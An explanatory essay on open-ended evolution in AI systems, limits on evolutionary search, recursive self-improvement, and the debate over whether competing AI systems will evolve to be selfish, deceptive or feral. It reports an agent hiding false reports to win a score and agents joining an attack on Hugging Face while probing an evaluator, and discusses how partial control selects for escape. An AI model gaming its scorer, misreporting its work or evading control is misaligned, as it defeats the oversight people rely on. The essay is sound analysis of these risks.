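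The original POET could vary only a few features, such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps. *Enhanced POET* (2020) replaced them with neural networks that could generate terrain of almost any shape. To measure progress, it counted the courses that were suitably difficult when created and eventually solved by some walker. This count levelled off with the original features but kept rising throughout the experiment with the neural networks. This is one of the clearest cases of researchers removing a suspected limit and seeing progress continue, although every course was still a strip of ground to walk along.

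A program that can invent any task needs a way to avoid pointless ones. Kicking a ball into a goal from a thousand slightly different positions gives a thousand learnable tasks but hardly any variety. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, on the grounds that its training on human writing captures such preferences. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or only by how fast the agent was learning.

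Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, have language models write the tasks as well. The system repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task from the archive at random and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including failures.
2. Have a language model describe a new task that is interesting and learnable.
3. Have a language model write code for the simulated world, the reward and a check for success.
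4. Compare the task with similar ones in the archive, and discard it if a model finds it uninteresting.
5. Train a robot on it by reinforcement learning, starting from the controller for the most similar solved task.
6. Store the task as solved, or revise it if the robot fails. After a set number of attempts, store it as a failure.

Existing tasks act as parents, and the language model is the variation operator. In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the system then combined the two in a new task. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. Leaving out what the robot failed at keeps the tasks learnable, but it may steer the system away from the skills it most needs.

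The longest run lasted 200 iterations, but no robot learned anything in it because Faldor and colleagues saved computing time by assuming every task could be solved. The tasks ranged from scoring goals to retrieving objects and crossing moving platforms, so the run is evidence that language models can keep inventing varied tasks at that scale.

They also did five shorter runs with training. In the one they show in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. These figures are approximate because the automatic success check agreed with human judges only 72.7% of the time. The robot was a simulated R2-D2 from *Star Wars* with six possible actions, and a separate controller learned each task.

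Faldor and colleagues counted new, interesting and solved tasks, and the count rose for as long as their resources allowed them to continue. They call this a high-water mark for the field. But a process that will stop at 1,000 tasks can look just like an endless one over its first 20. A language model also decided which tasks counted as interesting, so the measure of progress depended on the same kind of judgement that generated the tasks.

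More recent projects let language-model agents choose their own activities. *TerraLingua* (2026) places them in a shared world without preset objectives. It argues that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to specify in advance what they will measure, even though an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty they didn't anticipate. *OpenLife* (2026) gives its agents persistent memory and access to the world outside a closed simulation, and reports that they rewrote their identities and altered their surroundings. It describes itself as only a starting point for artificial life in the open world.

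The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents edit their own code and come closer to evolution by selection, but their run ended after 80 iterations on a fixed benchmark.

### Why progress stalls

Packard and colleagues write that researchers often define a very large space of possible entities and start evolution in a small corner of it. The system looks open-ended until it has used up the space. *Enhanced POET* delayed this point by using a richer space. OMNI-EPIC extends the space to anything that its simulator, PyBullet, can represent. Faldor and colleagues suggest that letting the system modify the simulator or write a new one would remove this limit, but they haven't tried it.

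A search can also be limited by what it can find in the time available. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) call part of this problem the vocabulary gap. They argue that current AI systems mostly recombine concepts that people have supplied and rarely create lasting new ones.

Suppose a programming language has ten symbols and a search can test a million programs. The language can express a solution in nine symbols, but there are a billion programs of that length, so the search will almost certainly miss it. If a new word replaces a five-symbol fragment, the solution shrinks to five symbols. The language now has 11 symbols and 161,051 programs of that length, and the search can test them all. Defining the word takes five symbols and each use saves four, so the word reduces the total length after two uses.

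Cao and Yang acknowledge that some programs already do this on a small scale. DreamCoder turns code fragments that recur in its solutions into reusable functions, then uses them to solve further tasks, though people provide the tasks and the evaluator. As a harder test, Cao and Yang imagine showing five apples and seven chairs to a model that has never seen any mathematics, to see whether it would invent the concept of number. They argue that no current system could, but they offer no experiment to support this. The test would be difficult to run on today's language models because their training text is full of references to numbers.

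Cao and Yang's second gap, the verifier gap, concerns fixed scorers. Some ideas can be checked only slowly, such as a drug that needs years of trials, but others are useful only for problems that nobody can yet formulate, so no existing score can measure their value. Cao and Yang give the example of entropy, a concept whose value became clear through the theories and technologies it later made possible. A search that keeps only what raises its current score would discard such an idea.

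Novelty search partly tests the claim that fixed scorers cause stalling, and its success in the maze supports that claim. But it still uses a fixed measure, because people specify how to compare two behaviours. Kachler and Miras removed the fitness function, and their predators improved while their prey did not. Neither experiment included a scorer that developed new standards. Any system that closes the verifier gap will also have to prevent candidates from changing the standards in their own favour, which is one reason the Hyperagents project kept its evaluator fixed.

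A simple environment can also leave evolution with nothing to select for. Delarboulas and colleagues note that a robot in the middle of an empty space has only one experience, of nothing in sight, so rewarding varied experience does not encourage it to explore. Adams and colleagues tested the effect of the environment directly and found that a larger share of their rows passed when the environment was wider.

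Expanding the range of problems is not enough if solutions fail to keep up, as Winters and Charbonneau (2025) show in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*. Their simulated societies have a string of bits for their technology and another for their needs and problems. Both strings can change and grow. A society's resources are

$$R = C_S E - C_T(1-E)$$

where C_S and C_T are the lengths of the problem string and the technology string, and E, from 0 to 1, measures how well they match. With 20 bits each and a match of 0.9, a society earns 18 − 2 = 16. If its problems grow to 40 bits while its technology stays at 20, the match can be at most 0.5, and its income falls to 10 or less. If the technology then grows to 40 bits and the match returns to 0.9, the society earns 32.

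Most of the model's simulated societies ran out of resources before they reached lasting growth. Open-ended growth was extremely rare, and occurred only when problems and technology evolved together, with enough random change to prevent stagnation and enough selection to keep them matched. The model describes human technology very abstractly, but its result gives reason not to expect open-endedness just because the problem space can grow.

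Loss of diversity is easier to test. Removing either OMNI-EPIC's archive or its judgements of interest made its tasks significantly less varied. Language models may also limit diversity. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, and in 28 of those categories a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. If different models propose the same few ideas, using several of them as variation operators may add less variety than expected. The census didn't test an evolving system, though, and a prompt that includes earlier tasks might draw out less common answers.

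Limited computing power is the most common practical reason for stopping. Enlarging Geb's world increased complexity, but the computing power required grew exponentially. *Enhanced POET* improved on its predecessor by changing what the search could express, so computing power is not the only obstacle. No experiment described here has removed all of these limits at once.

### The extra distance for robots

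*PEPA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that a real four-legged robot in an office building has open-ended characteristics. A language model sets the robot's daily goals, based on a description of its personality and a record of its experiences. The paper argues that the robot meets Adams's criterion if it generates an unlimited series of goals and never follows the same trajectory twice.

That test is far too easy. Small differences in friction and battery charge keep any real robot from repeating a path exactly, so a robot vacuum cleaner would pass. The original criterion is impossible to check on a robot. A robot with 100 on-off variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and at 20 steps per second it would have to run for about 2 × 10²¹ years to take more steps than it has states. PEPA also has no population, only a single robot with a fixed body that revises its goals.

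A physical population would have the advantage of a much richer environment than PyBullet, but its generations would be slow and expensive. Lipson and Pollack's printer needed at least 12 hours per body, so making one body for each of OMNI-EPIC's 200 iterations would take at least 100 days, not counting the time the robots would need to learn. If robots followed the same pattern as Geb, gaining what ten doublings provide would require a population of 30 to grow to more than 30,000.

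Researchers can avoid most of this cost by copying only controllers. In 2012 Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier applied open-ended evolution to real wheeled robots, each of which sent its controller's genotype to others nearby. Kachler and Miras's simulation likewise reused the bodies of dead robots. A new controller then costs almost nothing, but the body, sensors and motors stay the same and limit what any controller can do.

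Evolving the robots' bodies as well brings back the cost of building them, and the set of available parts stays fixed, as it did in the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, where people supplied the motors and sensors. A program that writes a new function can use it at once, so software has no equivalent barrier. Robots are therefore further from open-ended evolution than programs are, and faster simulators would only partly close that gap.

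## Does being evolutionary imply unbounded growth?

Variation, inheritance and selection don't guarantee unlimited growth, because the one-gain search had all three and ended in two generations. Some evolutionary systems may still grow indefinitely, but they would need something more than those three.

### Four meanings of "unbounded"

People who call evolution unbounded may have any of four claims in mind:

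- **Endless novelty:** new forms keep appearing.
- **Capability without a ceiling:** the system eventually passes any level of capability, however slowly.
- **Accelerating capability:** improvement gets faster as it goes on.
- **Runaway copying:** the number of copies keeps multiplying.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. If mutations don't affect the score, a population can drift through new genotypes indefinitely without improving. Capability that grows with the logarithm of time has no ceiling, but a system that takes 1,000 generations to reach one level will take a million to reach twice that level. Capability can also accelerate for years and then level off. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would have about a billion descendants after ten hours, but none of them need be more capable than the first.

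The one-gain search has none of the four properties. It settles on a single gain with the maximum score, it improves by less in each generation, and the program fixes the number of offspring.

### Ceilings in the score and the genotype

Some fitness functions, such as the distance a robot travels, have no obvious maximum, unlike the one-gain controller's. A genotype of fixed length can still limit fitness, because a string of 100 bits, for example, has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. If each value always produces the same robot in the same environment, at least one of them has the highest possible fitness.

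Removing both limits is still not enough. Zhu and Van Roy consider an agent with infinitely many options whose values are independent, so the agent learns nothing about the others by trying one. They prove that the useful information this agent acquires grows at most with the logarithm of the number of trials, which is about 10 bits after 1,000 trials and 20 bits after a million. An endless supply of options helps much more when what the agent learns from one option applies to others.

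### How much information selection supplies

Selection also limits how fast a population can learn about its problem. Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, derive the limit by counting outcomes. Suppose an algorithm makes λ offspring per generation and keeps only the best. The scores can then affect the next generation in only λ ways, one for each offspring that might win. Over n generations, they can steer the search along at most λⁿ paths. Random mutations add variety, but they carry no information about where the answer lies. If the answer is equally likely to be any of N possibilities, the algorithm can find it reliably only if the number of generations is at least about

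$$n=\frac{\log N}{\log \lambda}$$

Keeping the best 1 of 1,000 offspring supplies at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information per generation, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Setting 20 numbers in a controller to within one part in 1,000 takes about 200 bits, and so at least 20 generations. With a million offspring per generation, the minimum is 10 generations, so testing 1,000 times as many candidates at best doubles the speed.

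The limit depends on how the algorithm selects. Keeping the best 500 of 1,000 candidates could supply almost 1,000 bits per generation, and using the complete ranking could supply about 8,500. Teytaud and Gelly's limit doesn't cover evolution strategies that weight candidates by their actual scores, or gradient-based learning. It restricts the rate of learning rather than the total, since 10 bits per generation would eventually add up to any amount. It therefore allows endless growth but rules out a sudden leap that comes entirely from picking one winner per generation.

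### Why the same algorithm can be fast or hopeless

How fast a search learns depends on the problem. The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps one string of bits, copies it with a few random changes, and replaces the original if the copy scores at least as well. In a 100-bit string, each bit has a 1% chance of flipping when copied.

Suppose the score is the number of correct bits. When k bits are wrong, the chance that a mutation corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is k × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about k/270. An improvement takes about five tries when 50 bits are wrong and about 270 when one is. The usual estimate for the whole search is e × n × ln n evaluations, where n is the number of bits and e is about 2.718. For 100 bits, this is about 1,250. The true average is somewhat lower because some mutations correct several bits at once.

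Now suppose the algorithm stays the same, but only the correct string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. A string with 99 correct bits scores no better than one with 50, so selection doesn't favor it. The search needs about 10³⁰ evaluations, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion per second. Lenski's digital organisms showed a milder version of this effect, since the hardest operation evolved only when simpler ones were also rewarded.

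This kind of search has a speed limit, even on easy problems. *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* (2019) shows that if an algorithm mutates one parent at a time and treats all bits alike, the number of evaluations it needs on any problem with a single best answer grows at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of bits. Testing many offspring at once saves time but raises the minimum number of evaluations. An algorithm can escape this limit if it combines several parents or is given information about which bits matter.

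### The error threshold

Mutation can destroy what selection has found. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that a population of replicating molecules loses its best sequence if the mutation rate passes a critical value, called the error threshold. Cerf (2014), in *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection*, found that a genetic algorithm has a similar threshold, which depends on

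$$\pi=\sigma\,(1-p_C)\,(1-p_M)^{\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the length of the genotype, p_M is the chance that each bit mutates, and p_C is the chance of crossover. The strength of selection, σ, is roughly the number of copies the best candidate would leave if copying were perfect, so π is roughly the number of intact copies it actually leaves. The best candidate's line will probably die out if π is below 1 and has a good chance of spreading if π is above 1.

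Suppose the best candidate makes two copies on average, there is no crossover, and each bit has a 1% chance of mutating. With 50 bits, the expected number of exact copies, π, is 2 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 1.21. With 100 bits it is only 0.73. Under these conditions, selection can maintain a genotype of at most 68 bits. Doubling the strength of selection raises this limit to only 137, so longer genotypes need more accurate copying.

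Even above the threshold, a small population can eventually lose its best candidate by chance, although Cerf shows that the typical time before this happens grows exponentially with population size. He also warns that his results hold for very large populations and may not carry over to practical problems.

Engineers can avoid the threshold by keeping an unaltered copy of the best candidate, as MAP-Elites does in each cell of its map. Some fitness functions have no sharp threshold. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* gives an example in which average fitness declines gradually as the mutation rate rises.

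*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a paradox that the error threshold creates for early life. Without enzymes to correct copying errors, genetic sequences had to stay short, but short sequences couldn't encode those enzymes. Life got past this limit, but that required better copying as well as more generations.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

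In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, any two search algorithms that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible fitness functions on a finite set of candidates. This can sound like a general limit on evolution.

For example, suppose there are three candidates and each scores either 0 or 1, which makes eight possible fitness functions. Whichever two candidates an algorithm tests, it finds at least one 1 in six of the eight functions. Using the first result to choose the second test doesn't help, because across all eight functions one candidate's score can't be used to predict another's.

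Real problems are usually more orderly. In the corridor, a gain of 2.9 steers almost as well as a gain of 3, so when one value scores well, nearby values are worth trying. The theorem shows that an algorithm can have an advantage only if its way of varying candidates suits the problem, which isn't guaranteed for an evolutionary algorithm. It doesn't show that evolution is no better than guessing at designing robots, and it sets no limit on capability.

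### Ways past the limits

Each of these limits depends on something staying fixed, such as the length of the genotype, the problem or the method of making variants. An evolving system may be able to change each of these things.

Genotypes can lengthen, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. GOLEM's machines, for example, started with no parts and gained bars and neurons. But the ability to grow doesn't ensure growth. In Winters and Charbonneau's model of technology, the same basic process of variation and selection led to collapse, stagnation or accelerating growth. About 98% of the runs ended with the society's resources exhausted. Even at the setting where societies most often survived, only about 11% lasted the full 10,000 generations. Under the strongest selection, the average technology was only about 11 bits long, although one run reached 2,979. At some other settings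 growth accelerated, because a society with more resources could make more attempts at improvement.

If opponents also improve, a limit on the score doesn't limit capability. A player's win rate can't exceed 100%, but winning half of all games against ever-stronger opponents takes ever more skill. Competition can also produce cycles instead of improvement. A population playing rock-paper-scissors may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting better. The environment can also change too fast for a population to follow. *Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fittness-Landscapes* shows that if selection is weak, the genotype long and the target fast-moving, a population loses track of the best genotype at any mutation rate.

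The way evolution works can itself evolve. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes how living things have changed the variants they produce, the selection they face and the units that reproduce. For example, changes in how a body develops can let several traits vary in a coordinated way. But selection favors what works now, so such changes may hinder later adaptation as easily as help it. The paper uses models of learning in neural networks to explore how evolution could improve its own ability to adapt. In artificial systems, there is still little evidence of lasting improvement. Hyperagents that had already evolved their method of improvement did better early on in a new task, but their final results weren't significantly better.

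A language model adds information that selection did not supply. For example, the three changes that would let the corridor robot correct for the speed of its drift amount to about 30 bits if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. Selection that keeps the best 1 of 1,000 needs at least three generations to supply that much, but a language model may supply it in one edit. The limit of 10 bits per generation then applies only to the information that comes from the scores. However, the information in the model itself grows only if someone trains it further, perhaps using programs that the search has found. Each improvement could then help produce the next, at a rate that depends on how much it helps.

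### When growth feeds on itself

A simple equation shows how much the strength of feedback matters. Let C stand for capability, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=C^{p}$$

The exponent p measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further improvement. If p is 0, capability has no effect on the speed.

| p | C at time 10 | Time to grow from 1 to 2 | Time to grow from 2 to 4 |
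|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 1 | About 22,000 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | None, because C becomes infinite at time 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Capability grows without limit in each of these cases, but at very different speeds. With p = 0.5, capability gains more per unit of time as it grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into one unit of time. No real system can become infinitely capable, so the equation must stop applying before then. Growth can also reach a ceiling even when feedback is strong. For example, multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − C/1,000) makes capability level off at 1,000 whatever the value of p.

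Being evolutionary doesn't determine p. In the 100-bit search, progress slows because each correct bit leaves fewer mistakes for a mutation to fix, whereas in Winters and Charbonneau's fastest runs, progress sped up. Researchers therefore have to measure the feedback in each system repeatedly, since it can change as the system grows.

### Is AI research accelerating itself?

Economists have recently tried to measure this kind of feedback in AI research, where AI systems help to develop their successors. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, as in the equation, growth fizzles out if total feedback is below 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and accelerates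 if it is above 1.

To estimate whether feedback is strong enough, they multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency is higher when reaching a given capability takes less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.
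- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** They put this at about 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, rise with the computing power used in training.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportion by which research effort rises for each extra point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

The product exceeds 1 if the last number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

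Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). This is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

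The conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose". The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe AI's effect on research is increasing. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

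An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can speed up only one. Even if that process came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such brief accelerations growth spurts. AI might also become much better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms without improving as much at other work.

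In a simple simulation from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This doesn't conflict with the finding that present feedback seems too weak, because the result depends on assuming full automation of software research.

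The condition in Cunningham's model would be the same whether AI systems found better algorithms by evolution, by gradients or by reasoning from theory, because it doesn't involve a population, mutation or selection. To find out whether progress will accelerate, researchers need to know how much each improvement helps to produce the next one, and they can't infer that from the fact that a process is evolutionary.

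### Life on Earth as a precedent

Life on Earth is the best reason to expect more from evolution than artificial systems have shown so far. Variation and selection led from single cells to people who build computers, without a designer. This proves that evolution can produce general intelligence, but not that it is likely to, or that capability must keep rising. Most organisms are still microbes, and many parasites have lost abilities that their ancestors had.

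In their 2012 paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider the argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so too, if necessary by running an evolutionary process on computers. The difficulty is an observer selection effect. Whether intelligence arises on one in ten planets with life or one in a trillion, everyone who asks how likely this was lives on a planet where it did arise. Its appearance on Earth may therefore be weak evidence about the odds.

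How weak this evidence is depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. On one view, people should favour hypotheses under which more observers exist, which would support the idea that intelligence evolves easily. Other views give that idea less support or none.

Other intelligent animals provide evidence less vulnerable to this problem. Octopuses and crows solve difficult problems, and their lineages separated from the human one long before any of them had complex brains, so some steps towards intelligence have happened more than once. But these animals share the earliest steps with humans, including the origin of life and of complex cells, so they can't show how improbable those steps were.

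Another approach is to estimate how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra put this at about 10⁴¹ operations. She estimated that all the nervous systems alive at any one time perform roughly 10²⁵ operations per second, and multiplied this by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds over which they evolved. The largest published estimate for training an AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 200 trillion times less. The computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold per year since 2010, according to an analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that pace, closing the gap would take 20 to 24 years, and shortages of electricity or money could slow the growth well before then.

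Cotra's figure may overestimate what engineers would need. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, whereas engineers can select directly for intelligence, and language models learn from text that people have already written. The figure may also be too low, because it counts only the activity of nervous systems, and repeating evolution faithfully would require simulating bodies and their surroundings as well. The gap therefore doesn't prove that human-level AI is far away, and closing it wouldn't guarantee success. If intelligence arises on only one in a trillion planets with life, 10⁴¹ operations would be enough for only one attempt, which would almost certainly fail.

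## What do arguments about AI risk take from evolution?

In arguments about AI risk, evolution is mainly a reason to expect that AI systems that compete and reproduce will put their own spread ahead of people's interests. The danger doesn't depend on unbounded growth in capability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence. Copying alone can also do harm. If each copy of a program leaves an average of 1.2 new copies before someone deletes it, 1,000 copies become about 6,200 in ten generations. If the program is equally capable but each copy leaves an average of 0.8, only about 107 remain.

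Two other arguments are easy to confuse with the claim that AI systems will evolve to be selfish, but they don't depend on it. The first, "instrumental convergence", is the idea that survival and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable AI might seek them even if it never went through natural selection. The second uses evolution only as an analogy for training. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, yet they use contraception, so an AI trained towards one goal may end up with another.

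### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Samuel Butler predicted the supremacy of machines in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that many early predictions of this kind wrongly assumed that evolution drives life towards perfection. They credit Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, with a more rigorous argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). In outline, it runs:

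1. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and pass on their traits.
2. AI systems will form such a population.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfishness. Altruism evolves only in special conditions, such as between relatives or where favours are returned.
4. Those conditions are unlikely to hold for AI systems that surpass humans in every kind of thinking.
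5. Advanced AI will therefore tend to become selfish and dominant.

The first premise comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. For the second, the lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) give several reasons to expect many different AIs instead of one. Multiple AIs can work in parallel, serve different groups and avoid a single point of failure. Traits can pass from one AI to the next when developers copy a model, fine-tune it or reuse its design and training data.

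Competition then provides the selection. Companies and governments that hand more decisions to the most effective AI agents will beat their rivals, and Hendrycks expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because a company that holds back falls behind.

Whether AIs are likely to become selfish depends largely on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses the word for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI could be selfish in this sense by helping to develop more intelligent AIs that people happen to understand less well, even if it wanted nothing for itself. Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish if its own survival is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Market competition could easily produce the first kind of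 selfishness without the second, so evidence that people are losing influence to AI doesn't show that AI systems have a drive to survive.

### Boudry and Friederich's reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too. They vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. What selection favours depends on who or what decides which individuals reproduce. Their own argument is:

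1. Natural selection tends to produce selfish drives when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses what reproduces.
2. People choose which AI systems to develop, copy and release, and they have reasons to reject selfish ones.
3. Competition between AI developers therefore gives no good reason to expect selfish AI.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test, current AI is domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. AI development also differs from textbook natural selection because engineers borrow ideas from competing products and make large, planned changes.

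This argument doesn't show that AI is harmless, and Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Markets are a harder case because they can produce results that no company intended. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. These examples disprove the claim that competition always erodes safety, but the AI market will reward safety only if customers can recognize an unsafe product and have a reason to avoid it. Airline passengers have a reason because a crash can kill them, whereas people who use an AI system may never notice the harm it does to others. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge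 that AI also has far more uses to regulate than a reactor and that its designers understand it less well.

An AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the idea of a scheming AI, but selection can favour concealment without any such motive. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a top score by hiding its false reports, although people controlled the whole search.

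A system under human control can also do serious harm without reproducing. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. That explanation doesn't depend on a drive to survive or on generations of blind selection.

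### Breeder and ecosystem settings

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) published a warning about "evolvable AI" by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder settings, where people decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction, from ecosystem settings, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example.

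The three suggest that evolvable AI could become a new major transition in evolution, a change in the kind of thing that evolves. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly 4 billion years.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore agree with Boudry and Friederich that it matters who controls reproduction. But they doubt that breeders can keep control of AI:

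1. Farmers bred plants and animals for traits, such as the taste of milk, that don't affect people's ability to control them.
2. Developers select AI for cognitive ability.
3. People control other species because of their own greater cognitive ability.
4. Breeding AI for ability therefore tends to erode the control that breeding depends on.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control than before. He thinks a drive for dominance would have to be programmed in or come from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example shows that more ability doesn't always mean less control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas skill at persuading people or finding security flaws could help an AI resist being stopped. Even so, an argument from ability alone doesn't establish that an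 AI would tend to resist.

Animal breeders call a version of this problem a correlated response. Suppose ability and controllability have a correlation of −0.3 among candidate AI systems. In the simplest statistical model, candidates two standard deviations above average in ability are, on average, 0.6 standard deviations below the mean in controllability. If the correlation is zero, selecting for ability does not reduce controllability. Developers can also select for both, though they may have to give up some ability. The outcome depends on the correlation and how much weight developers give to control, and neither can be estimated for AI from dogs or chess programs.

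Another dispute concerns models that anyone can download and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this situation resembles an ecosystem more than a farm, because so many people copy and select the models. A company may select for docility, but later users may prefer models that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also shaped crops and dogs, and that people are still doing the selecting even when the selection is harmful.

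He is right that having many breeders doesn't make selection blind, but this offers little protection, because a program bred to evade filters will evade them whoever bred it. The boundary between breeding and blind selection also isn't sharp. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed merely by keeping the animals they like. A website that promotes the chatbots that hold users' attention longest could similarly select for manipulation without anyone planning it.

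### Why partial control can make things worse

The *PNAS* paper also warns that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For example, a clean-up might delete 99% of the ordinary copies of a self-copying program but none of a resistant variant that starts as one copy in 1,000. Both kinds multiply equally fast between clean-ups.

| Clean-ups so far | Resistant share of the copies |
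|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 90.9% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The first clean-up looks like a success because it removes nearly 99% of all copies, but the surviving copies evolve, and the third clean-up removes less than 10%. If the first had deleted every copy, nothing would have been left to evolve, which is why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction.

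Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but instead of a catastrophe he expects an arms race in which defenders also change their methods, with the help of well-behaved AI. He points out that computer viruses have circulated for decades without causing a disaster and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The record of computer viruses is weaker evidence than it seems. Boudry and Friederich note in their joint paper that most computer viruses have no source of mutation, so they copy themselves without evolving. A parasite can also kill many hosts without wiping out the species. Boudry mentions an exception to his pattern, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but he attributes their extinction to the humans' far greater intelligence. He expects feral AI to face capable AI opponents, which assumes that those opponents stay reliable.

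### The letters of July 2026

Boudry also published a version of his essay in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and condensed the essay into a letter to *PNAS*, "Domesticated, not feral". In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour because they can't fully understand its workings. Tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 independent tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a million uses would produce about ten disasters.

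Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing genetics. That answers the claim that such selection is blind, but not the worry about rare failures. Boudry and Friederich's own paper mentions potato breeding that produced poisonous plants. Growers can stop planting a poisonous variety, but a fault in a widely used AI model is present in every copy.

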